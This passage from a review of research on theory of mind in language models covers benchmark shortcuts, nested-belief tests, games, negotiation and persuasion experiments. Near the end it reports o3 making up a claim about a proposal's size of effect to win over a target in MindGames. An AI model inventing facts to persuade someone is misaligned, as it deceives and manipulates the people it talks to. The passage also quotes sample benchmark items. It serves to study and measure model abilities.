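where "guessing" means choosing at random or always giving the most common answer, whichever does better. The researchers also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, gave the answer away.

Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM. Hi-ToM was the worst affected. One shortcut was to find the first person named in the question and give the object's location at the moment that person left. This rule scored 95% overall and 99% on third-order and fourth-order questions.

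Maya, Tom and Lena are in a hallway, and they all know that a key is in a drawer. Maya leaves. Tom moves the key to a jar while Lena watches, and then he leaves. Lena moves the key to a bowl and leaves too. Where does Maya think that Tom thinks that Lena thinks the key is?

The answer is the drawer. Working it out properly means considering what Maya knows about what Tom knows about Lena, but the rule gives the same answer using only the key's location when Maya left.

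The rule fails if we reverse the names, as in "Where does Lena think that Tom thinks that Maya thinks the key is?" The correct answer is still the drawer, because Lena and Tom both saw Maya leave before anyone moved the key. But the rule gives the bowl, where the key was when Lena left. A rule like this can score 99% only if the test contains very few questions on which it fails.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by building up the chain of beliefs in a question one person at a time and finding the event that settles each stage. The number of different events is the question's *effective order*.

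| Stage of the chain | Question starting with Maya | Question starting with Lena |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Maya thinks: drawer | Lena thinks: bowl |
| Two people | Maya thinks Tom thinks: drawer | Lena thinks Tom thinks: jar |
| Three people | Maya thinks Tom thinks Lena thinks: drawer | Lena thinks Tom thinks Maya thinks: drawer |
| Effective order | 1 | 3 |

Both questions are worded as third-order, but a single event determines the answer at every stage of the question that starts with Maya. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, only three had an effective order of four, and the average effective order was about two. ExploreToM and ToMi go up to second-order questions, and only 7% of those in ExploreToM and 36% of those in ToMi had an effective order of two.

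The case against ToMi is weaker than the case against Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues' two rules for ToMi apply to questions about where an object really is or where it was at the beginning. Those questions don't test beliefs, and following the object is the right way to answer them. The mistake is to average scores on these questions with scores on belief questions and call the result a theory-of-mind score.

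A dataset can also have a shortcut that models don't use. You and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol, one of the newest models, scores 80% on Hi-ToM when it reasons step by step. It would have scored about 95% if it had followed Zhong's rule. The risk that a model uses a shortcut is greater when developers train it on such questions, since it may then learn the shortcut.

### The newest models on harder questions

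You et al. then built their own test, HopToM, in which every main question has an effective order equal to the number of people in its chain. The stories involve deception, misunderstandings and news that arrives late. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to answer directly.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
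| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Three of these models miss more than a quarter of the first-order questions, although their predecessors rarely failed a Sally-Anne story. Step-by-step reasoning helps, but on the half of the test written as narratives, the four models still averaged only 55% across all orders when using it, and GPT-6 Sol scored only 42% on fourth-order questions.

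People found the questions even harder. In a small pilot with three stories, participants answered a third of the questions correctly overall and about 9% of those at the fourth and fifth orders. They couldn't reread the stories, so the comparison is unfair to them. Even so, people did far better on Street and colleagues' most deeply nested statements, scoring 82% to 98%. Some of that gap comes from the format, since guessing earns 50% on a true-or-false test and a majority vote hides individual mistakes. The rest may mean that people seldom keep track of four or five nested mental states, and that earlier tests seldom required them to.

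You and colleagues also raised the scores by having a model read each story once and record who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program then looked up the answers in those records. This method beat the best prompting methods by 22 percentage points on fourth-order questions and 38.5 on fifth-order questions.

Because the program searches the records with only a few fixed rules, much of the difficulty of deep questions must lie in keeping track of information. Osterhaus and colleagues raised a similar issue in research on children, asking whether older children gain a new concept or just enough memory to apply an old one. For these models, lapses in memory and record-keeping seem to account for a large part of the failure at higher orders.

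### What a pass means

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about whether models "have" theory of mind partly because some mean giving the same answers as people, while others mean computing those answers in a similar way. For example, a system that has memorised a table of products can give the right answer for any numbers in the table without multiplying. Both sides could be right, because most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while altered stories like Ullman's are meant to reveal differences in computation.

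Hu and colleagues think that tests should examine the computation behind a model's answers. They also warn of what they call "training away", in which researchers publish a story that a commercial model gets wrong and the developer can train the model on it. The model will then pass, but this may be no more of an advance than adding another line to a multiplication table. Harder stories don't completely solve the problem, because they also require more memory, vocabulary and knowledge of physical objects.

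Street and colleagues reply that we shouldn't deny that a model has an ability just because its methods differ from ours, provided those methods are general and robust. This seems the better standard for deciding whether theory of mind is a stepping stone to more complex abilities. An unfamiliar method that works across many situations could contribute to persuasion or planning, whereas a humanlike method wouldn't help with either if it worked only on stories about boxes and baskets.

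It is also hard to say what computation people perform, because they respond to surface cues too. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 fairly small models with publicly available weights. Fourteen of them responded differently depending on whether a character had seen an object move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks" there. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief even when the character had seen everything.

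### What a test score can say about other abilities

A high score on one theory-of-mind test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models that can process images two tests from psychology. In one, the model had to move a block for someone who couldn't see all of the blocks. In the other, it described animated triangles that seem to coax or mock each other. No model resembled typical adults on both. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all twelve scenes but, like the other eight models, described the triangles as acting less intentionally than adults do. The researchers showed the models the animations as grids of still frames, which may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, the result resembles Warnell and Redcay's finding that people's scores on different tests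 barely correlate.

Models that can answer questions about people's beliefs are not always able to change those beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models the same false-belief problems in two forms, as questions to answer and as goals to achieve by moving people and objects. GPT-5 did about equally well on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions.

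These results limit how researchers can use test scores to study whether theory of mind is a stepping stone to other abilities. Sally-Anne scores are now so close to perfect that they vary too little between models to reveal correlations with other abilities. Scores on deeply nested questions do vary, but if they mostly reflect how well a model keeps track of details, any correlation with skill at mathematics or programming could arise because those tasks require the same skill.

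Failures on theory-of-mind tests can be more informative than successes if they persist no matter how researchers phrase the question or how long the model reasons. For example, if a model kept failing fourth-order questions on HopToM but negotiated as well as a model that passes them, fourth-order theory of mind would not be a prerequisite for negotiating at that level.

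## From inferring a mental state to acting on it

Understanding someone helps a system persuade, negotiate or cooperate only if the system acts on that understanding. A shop assistant might realise that a customer is in a hurry and still begin a ten-minute demonstration. Similarly, language models often answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly, then make a prediction or choice that doesn't fit the answer.

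### Four steps from observation to choice

A planner, which could be a person or a program, can take account of someone else's mind by observing what they do, inferring the mental state behind it, predicting how they would respond to each action the planner could take, and choosing the action with the best expected result.

For the inference, researchers often use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. If a is the observed action and m is a mental state that might explain it, then

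P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability of the mental state before the planner saw anything, and P(a | m) is the probability that someone in that state would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The planner multiplies the two numbers for every possible mental state, then scales the results so they add up to 1. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) describes this approach as inverse planning because it works backward from an action to the beliefs and goals that would have produced it.

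A language model can supply some of these probabilities. *AutoToM* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether an action is likely given a character's goal and belief. Such probabilities, whether or not they come from a language model, are useful only if they differ between mental states. For example, seeing someone open a door for a colleague doesn't reveal whether they did it out of thoughtfulness or habit if both make the action equally likely.

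For the prediction and the choice, let x be an action the planner could take, r a response to it, and U(x, r) the value of that outcome to the planner. The best action is the x that maximises

Σ P(m | a) × P(r | m, x) × U(x, r), summed over every m and r

This is the average value of taking action x, with each combination of mental state and response weighted by its probability.

Gurney and Marsella treat inferring beliefs as separate from the prediction and planning that use its output, and from the process that determines whether to think about the other person's mind at all. If they are right, a system could be able to infer mental states perfectly and still act badly, because it doesn't start the inference when it needs to or uses the result poorly.

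### A worked example

A seller can make one of two offers. Half of buyers care mainly about price and half mainly about speed, and the seller can't tell them apart by looking.

| Offer | Earned if accepted | Speed buyers who accept | Price buyers who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, fast delivery | 100 | 90% | 20% |
| Discount, slow delivery | 70 | 30% | 90% |

With no other evidence, the seller should ask for the full price:

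full price: 100 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 55

discount: 70 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 42

Now suppose the buyer's first question is about price. If 70% of price buyers ask this and only 20% of speed buyers do, Bayes' rule gives

P(price buyer | question) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 7/9

or about 78%. The discount is now the better offer:

full price: 100 × (2/9 × 0.9 + 7/9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

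discount: 70 × (2/9 × 0.3 + 7/9 × 0.9) ≈ 54

The discount is better whenever the chance of a price buyer is above about 62%. The seller therefore doesn't need an exact probability, and an inference changes the choice only if it moves the estimate across that threshold.

The seller could also ask what matters most to the buyer. If the answer reveals the buyer's type, the seller earns an average of 90 from speed buyers and 63 from price buyers, or 76.5 overall. That is 21.5 more than the 55 the seller could expect without evidence, so asking is worthwhile if the time or goodwill lost is worth less than 21.5. Just listening for a question about price adds only about 8, because some price buyers never ask and some speed buyers do.

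But knowing the buyer's type may not help a seller who is wrong about how that type responds. Suppose a seller always identifies the type correctly but believes that 70% of price buyers would pay full price for fast delivery. The seller expects to earn an average of 70 from price buyers at full price and 63 at a discount, so never offers the discount. The seller actually earns an average of 90 from speed buyers and 20 from price buyers, or 55 overall, the same as a seller who doesn't know the buyer's type.

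This makes stepping stones harder to identify. Theory of mind may be a component of good selling, but training a seller to infer mental states more accurately might not increase sales if the seller is held back by poor predictions. We also can't tell from poor sales which step went wrong.

### Planning to change someone's mind

In the example so far, the seller adapts to what the buyer wants without trying to change it. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, point out that people also use theory of mind to plan how to change others' thoughts and actions, for instance when they teach, calm someone down or try to make a good impression. *Planning theory of mind* means using a causal model of another's mind to choose actions that change what the other believes or does.

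Suppose slow delivery takes six weeks and price buyers haven't realised this. If the seller tells them, some will decide that they care about speed after all. A seller who knows that a customer is a price buyer can expect to earn 63 by offering the discount. The seller can expect to earn more by mentioning the six weeks and then asking for full price, if doing so changes the minds of more than about 61% of price buyers.

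To make this plan, the seller needs some idea of why price buyers turn down fast delivery. A record of which offers buyers accepted in the past wouldn't help, because nobody has tried the remark before. Ho and colleagues contrast planning with two less demanding alternatives, predicting others from statistical patterns in their behaviour and repeating whatever has worked before. Planning is more useful in new situations, but it requires an efficient way to search, since the number of things one might say is practically unlimited.

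Success in a familiar game is therefore poor evidence of planning theory of mind. For instance, the Coloured Trails program that learned from records of human play never had to work out how a new kind of remark would affect anyone's beliefs. MindGames, a persuasion game for language models, tests this kind of planning more directly.

The buyer may be modelling the seller too. Computer scientists often describe planning with incomplete information as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the planner can't see the full state of the world and so keeps a probability for each possible state. Fei and Zhao (2026) explain in *Mental World Modeling* that interactive POMDPs include models of other agents in that state. Those agents may also model the planner, including the planner's models of them, so in practice the planner has to stop at some depth.

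Even one extra level can change the best choice. If the seller starts offering a discount on fast delivery to anyone who asks about price, speed buyers have a reason to ask as well. If they ask as often as price buyers do, the question no longer distinguishes the two groups, and the seller is back to 50:50. A seller who had considered how buyers would respond to the policy could have foreseen this.

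### Knowing what someone believes but not what they will do

Three explanations are likely when a model states someone's belief correctly but then predicts or acts wrongly. The model may lack an ability that the later step requires. It may have the ability but not use it unless the prompt mentions it. Or it may not base its choice on its prediction.

Experimenters can tell these possibilities apart by helping the model at different points. A reminder of what the person believes should help a model that has the ability but doesn't use it, but not one that lacks the ability. If the model's predictions don't affect its choices, it will choose badly even when someone tells it exactly what the other person is about to do.

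*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models apply what they infer about a person's mental state. The researchers used language models to write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators had approved in every respect. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", which might prompt a model to think about minds. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary was aware of the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and, after stating that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

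The latest results cover 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
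| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 correctly inferred almost every time that Mary was unaware of the mould, yet it predicted behaviour correctly in fewer than two thirds of the stories. It also predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, an older model, so the gap doesn't simply close as models improve. High reasoning effort raised o1's behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%.

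Scores of 10% or 15% on judgement are far below chance, so these models were consistently giving the wrong answer. They judged Mary as if she had known about the mould. The wording may explain part of this, since "reasonable" could mean "sensible given all the facts", and buying mouldy chips is not. But people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain everything.

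Gu and colleagues then tried to help three of the models by instructing them to consider everyone's mental state, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or showing them their own answers to the awareness question.

| Model and question | No help | Told to consider mental states | Step-by-step reasoning | Shown its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
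| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

The reminder contained only information that the models could work out for themselves, but it closed most of the gap on behaviour questions, and almost all of it for Claude. These models could evidently predict what an unaware person would do, and usually failed because they didn't consider what the person knew.

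One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. A neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger of the snake but did not consider whether the neighbour knew about it. It concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

The judgement results are harder to explain, because GPT-4o and Llama scored below 50% even after the reminder. They may not treat ignorance as an excuse, or they may apply a different standard of "reasonable" from the people who wrote the test. The reminder experiment also covered only three models, none of them trained to reason before answering, so it doesn't establish why GPT-5 fails.

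Performance also depended on the setting. For example, most models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products with hidden problems. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert in such stories. This variation is another sign that the models can make these predictions but don't do so reliably.

### Predicting a move but not responding to it

In SimpleToM the model only has to say what someone else will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, studied whether models can also choose a good response. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward a model misses by not playing the best strategy against its actual partner:

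regret = Σ (reward from the best strategy − reward the model earned), summed over all rounds

Gu and colleagues classify predicting behaviour as an applied skill, while Riemer and colleagues classify it as part of literal theory of mind.

In Riemer and colleagues' simplest experiment, the player faced 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a good player soon settles on paper and wins nearly every round. A player that chooses at random breaks even on average, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1 per round. For comparison, the researchers used a simple program that tried out its options efficiently, learned which one scored best and predicted the opponent's next move by counting its past moves.

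| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-count program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's move almost as accurately as the program did but played little better than chance. If it had chosen the move that beat its own prediction, it would have lost almost nothing.

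Random play is the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can exploit it, but it is a poor response to an opponent who has played rock a hundred times in a row. Riemer and colleagues accept that it is a sensible standard for a closed system in which every player is an AI. They argue that it is the wrong standard for systems that deal with people, who are rarely perfect players.

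These results suggest that the models' predictions had little effect on their choices. Putting the predictions into the prompt didn't solve the problem. When Mixtral saw accurate predictions before choosing, its regret was 0.643, slightly worse than without them.

Riemer and colleagues also gave a later model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. Its regret fell to 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising reward. This is far better than chance but worse than the frequency-count program, which had to learn both the opponent's habits and the value of each outcome.

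The gap was larger in two other games. In the iterated Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Llama-3's regret was 0.785 with the same help, compared with 0.211 for the program. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, Llama-3's regret was 0.767 and the program's was 0.086. The Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence, because a model that prefers to cooperate will have high regret however well it understands its partner, a problem that doesn't arise in rock-paper-scissors.

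Long prompts may be part of the problem. When Riemer and colleagues removed the table of payoffs but kept the opponent's next move and the record of earlier rounds, Llama-3's regret fell again in rock-paper-scissors, to 0.103, and fell to 0.241 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model seems to have had trouble combining the payoffs with the other information, which would hurt its choices even in a game that didn't involve another mind. So "not connected" describes the failure well, but the cause may be that the model lacks a more general skill.

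By contrast, the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one, played better than the frequency-count program but predicted the opponent's move only 64% of the time. It may have learned to repeat whatever won, the kind of habit that Ho and colleagues contrast with planning. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own, its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program. It also did very badly against such an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but better than the program in the Battle of the Sexes.

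Models can also act well without predicting well in tasks that aren't social. In *Acting Without Knowing* (Allen, 2026), models that process images placed tools in a scene to solve physical puzzles, and they often succeeded while mispredicting what their actions would do. Since a similar gap between action and prediction appears in physical tasks, the gap in games is less likely to reflect something peculiar to theory of mind.

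The problem may be more general. *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) suggests that the part of a current AI system that talks to the user doesn't seem to control the part that writes code or prose. If so, we should expect a model's answers about other minds to be a poor guide to its behaviour. But Yudkowsky based this view mainly on personal experience with two models, and it needs support from experiments like those of Riemer and colleagues.

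The game results also come from fairly old models with publicly available weights. GPT-5's results in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game and on Slater and colleagues' tasks suggest that some newer models do not have this problem, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did much worse when it had to act.

### Negotiating with a partner whose preferences are hidden

It is easy to infer that Mary can't see through a Pringles can or that an opponent always plays rock. The other side's priorities in a negotiation are much harder to infer, and getting them wrong costs money. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built negotiations in which they knew exactly what each side wanted and what every possible deal was worth.

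Two AI agents negotiated over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, each with five possible settings. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing and only had to realize it. Other issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. Because there were only 3,125 possible deals, the researchers could check every one.

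The 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after an average of about six turns. But only 0.7% of their deals were efficient, meaning no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. On average, the deals wasted 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, they missed the best outcome in 76.6% of deals.

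Efficiency is a strict standard, so Li and colleagues compared these deals with all the packages that both sides would accept. On average, 1.1% of those packages are efficient and 24.8% get the shared issue right, about the same as the agents' deals. The packages waste an average of 24.1% of the value, slightly more than the agents did. Human negotiators also tend to assume conflict where none exists, and the experiment had no human participants, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better.

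The researchers then asked a model to read the finished transcripts from one side's position and report what the other side wanted. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of the lowest value the partner would accept was off by 23 points on average, which could easily make an impossible deal look acceptable. In the terms of the worked example, the model often fails to distinguish a price buyer from a speed buyer. Its inference is therefore weak even before it has to predict what the partner will do or choose a response.

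To find out why, Li and colleagues had the model read the same transcripts in the role of an outside analyst with its own private payoffs. When these payoffs matched the partner's, the model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. When they were the inverse of the partner's, accuracy fell to 51.6%. The transcripts were identical, so the difference of 15 percentage points must come from the analyst's own payoffs, an effect Li and colleagues call projection. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

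In Bayes' rule, projection means setting P(m) from one's own preferences. This is sensible when people tend to want the same things, but it can lead to worse decisions when they don't. If our seller cares about low prices and assumes that 80% of buyers do too, the seller will offer everyone the discount and earn 42 on average instead of 55.

When the researchers gave the analyst a stake that they had neither matched to the partner's nor inverted, it was right 53.8% of the time. Projection made the model look more perceptive when its interests matched the partner's. But projection can't explain all of the mistakes, because the analyst with matching preferences was still wrong a third of the time, even though assuming that the partner wanted the same things would have given it the right answer.

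Another result is less convincing. When the model was asked what its partner believed about the model's priorities, its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than the mind behind it. But the same model answered all of these questions for both sides, so it may have done well partly by predicting its own answers.

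The audit also does not show how much better inference would improve the deals. Pairs with more accurate guesses got the shared issue right somewhat more often (26.7% against 18.8%) but wasted nearly as much value (20.0% against 21.3%). These are only correlations, and something else, such as clearer messages, could explain both differences. As Li and colleagues suggest, a better test would reveal some of the partner's preferences before the negotiation. If the agents still made wasteful deals with full knowledge of what the other side wanted, the problem would be how they search for a deal rather than their theory of mind.

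### Adding beliefs and intentions to world models

If models fail because they don't use their theory of mind, one remedy is to make using it a fixed step. Fei and Zhao's paper, from the end of July 2026, does this for world models, systems that predict how a situation will change after an action. Most world models track only physical things, so in the Sally-Anne story they would predict that Sally goes to the box.

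In Fei and Zhao's framework, each state of the world has a physical part and a mental part, which includes beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and social norms. Their system, MENTIS, has an ordinary language model fill in this state step by step, without further training. It describes the scene, works out what the person can see and infer, and predicts how each possible action would change the physical situation and people's minds. It then scores the predicted results and picks the action the person is most likely to take.

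Fei and Zhao tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 448 short scenarios in text, images or video, each with six possible next actions. The table gives average scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six chains of reasoning | 77.9 |
| Written notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
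| Structured description of physical and mental states | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS system | 87.9 |
| Full system without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full system without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

The full system was the best method for every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it helped most in scenes between people, where the score rose from 66.5 for a direct answer to 92.9. The gain was smaller in scenes mainly about objects and resources, where the score rose from 74.0 to 88.0. We would expect this difference if keeping track of minds caused part of the improvement.

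Fei and Zhao's results suggest that explicitly modelling mental states helps to predict human decisions, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that it is necessary. Step-by-step reasoning reached 74.6 without a separate record of mental states. Removing mental states from the full system lowered its score by 12.1 points, to slightly below the majority vote, but this also forced the system to choose without information that an ordinary model can take straight from the story. The drop is therefore good evidence that predicting what people do involves information about their minds, but weaker evidence that a model has to write that information down. Fei and Zhao also designed the test around the categories that MENTIS uses, which may have favoured their system.

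Their most useful experiment replaced the output of individual steps with correct answers written by people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7 with the full system. A correct description of the current situation added 2.8 points, and correct predictions of what each action would lead to added 3.5, the most of any single step. Correcting all the steps together raised the score to 97.0. Fei and Zhao infer that predicting change is the main bottleneck. The 0.7-point difference between the two steps is small, about three scenarios out of 448. Still, their inference fits the example of the seller who always knew the buyer's type and gained nothing from it, and training experiments on negotiation also suggest that predicting responses matters most.

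## Persuasion as a test of planning about other minds

Persuasion seems to call for planning theory of mind, since it aims to change what another person believes or does, but a persuader can also use stock arguments that work on most people. The usual experiments compare opinions before and after a conversation, so they can't distinguish between the two methods. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced MindGames, a game in which stock arguments rarely work.

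### How MindGames works

A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It adds a point for every change it likes, subtracts a point for every change it dislikes, and prefers the proposal with the most points.

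One of the five scenarios is about energy from the ocean. Suppose the target wants more energy, healthier marine ecosystems and stronger coastal economies, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know the facts in italics.

| Proposal | Energy production | Marine ecosystems | Coastal economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *increases* | no effect | no effect |
| B | *increases* | no effect | *increases* |
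| C | increases | *decreases* | no effect |

The target starts out preferring C, the only proposal it knows to have a benefit. Its scores change as it learns more.

| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases energy | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases energy and C harms ecosystems | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

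Praising A is not enough, because the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The persuader also has to criticise C and say nothing about B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two of the missing facts but loses by revealing all of them, because the target then sees that another proposal suits it better.

The target is a bot that believes every fact it hears and truthfully answers questions about what it knows and likes, but never volunteers information. Flattery and emotional appeals have no effect on it. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each.

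In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to ask the target for this information. Guessing is risky because a fact that helps persuade one target can dissuade another. If the target in the example disliked energy production, telling it that A produces more energy would make A less appealing.

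Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who picks n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that no harmful one does. The probability peaks at 7.5% when n is six. The researchers rounded this up to 10% and counted a persuader as successful only if it won significantly more than 10% of its games.

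### People asked questions and o1-preview made pitches

The 2025 study compared 124 people with several language models, with about 200 games per condition. People won 29% of hidden games, well above the 10% standard. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did not win significantly more than 10%. The paper's figures for the model's score are inconsistent, ranging from 10% to 20%, but people did significantly better. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of games, compared with 22% for people.

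In hidden games, o1-preview tended to start arguing before it had learned the target's beliefs and preferences. In its first message, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked about fewer of the target's beliefs and preferences than people did. In about an eighth of these games it revealed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened in revealed games. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

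Some changes to the instructions made a large difference. A hint about asking questions didn't help, but o1-preview won 60% of hidden games after seeing an example of perfect play, and 80% when it had to pick its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures. Moore and colleagues ran only 20 games of each version, so the true win rate with the menu could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even the low end of that range is twice people's win rate without a menu.

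So o1-preview could find out what a target thought and use the answer, but it usually didn't unless the format prompted it to. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in SimpleToM, where models predicted behaviour far better when reminded of what the person knew. The weaker models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also asked more questions in the modified versions of the game, but they didn't win more often.

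People's scores are hard to interpret too. Some participants never won and others won every time. A player has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many people never fully understood the instructions. This may be why people did no better in the revealed condition, where they could see the target's beliefs and preferences. That condition therefore favours a player with a good memory for details, and o1-preview's large lead there doesn't necessarily reflect better theory of mind.

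### Replacing the bot with people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with o3, a more capable OpenAI model from April 2025. The first experiment used the same bot and compared o3 with the people from the earlier study. In the second, the researchers assigned human targets likes and dislikes and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the third, the targets acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had measured with a survey.

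The table shows how often each persuader won, and how many questions about the target's mind and how many facts it used per game.

| Target and condition | Wins: people | Wins: o3 | Questions: people | Questions: o3 | Facts: people | Facts: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, hidden | 29% | 6% | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Bot, revealed | 22% | 65% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Role-player, hidden | 34% | 51% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
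| Role-player, revealed | 35% | 66% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Own preferences, hidden | 37% | 43% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Own preferences, revealed | 54% | 94% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

In the hidden condition, o3 did about as well against the bot as a persuader who picks facts at random. Such a persuader wins roughly 7.5% of the time with five or six facts. o3 asked questions, but often too late. In one conversation about AI policy, it spent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust before asking what the target liked and learning that the target disliked both. It then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although the game doesn't specify the size of any effect.

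Human targets were easier to persuade. In the second experiment, o3 won 51% of its hidden games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. It asked fewer than one question for every two of these games. Its lead over humans was not statistically significant in the hidden condition, but its lead in the revealed condition was significant.

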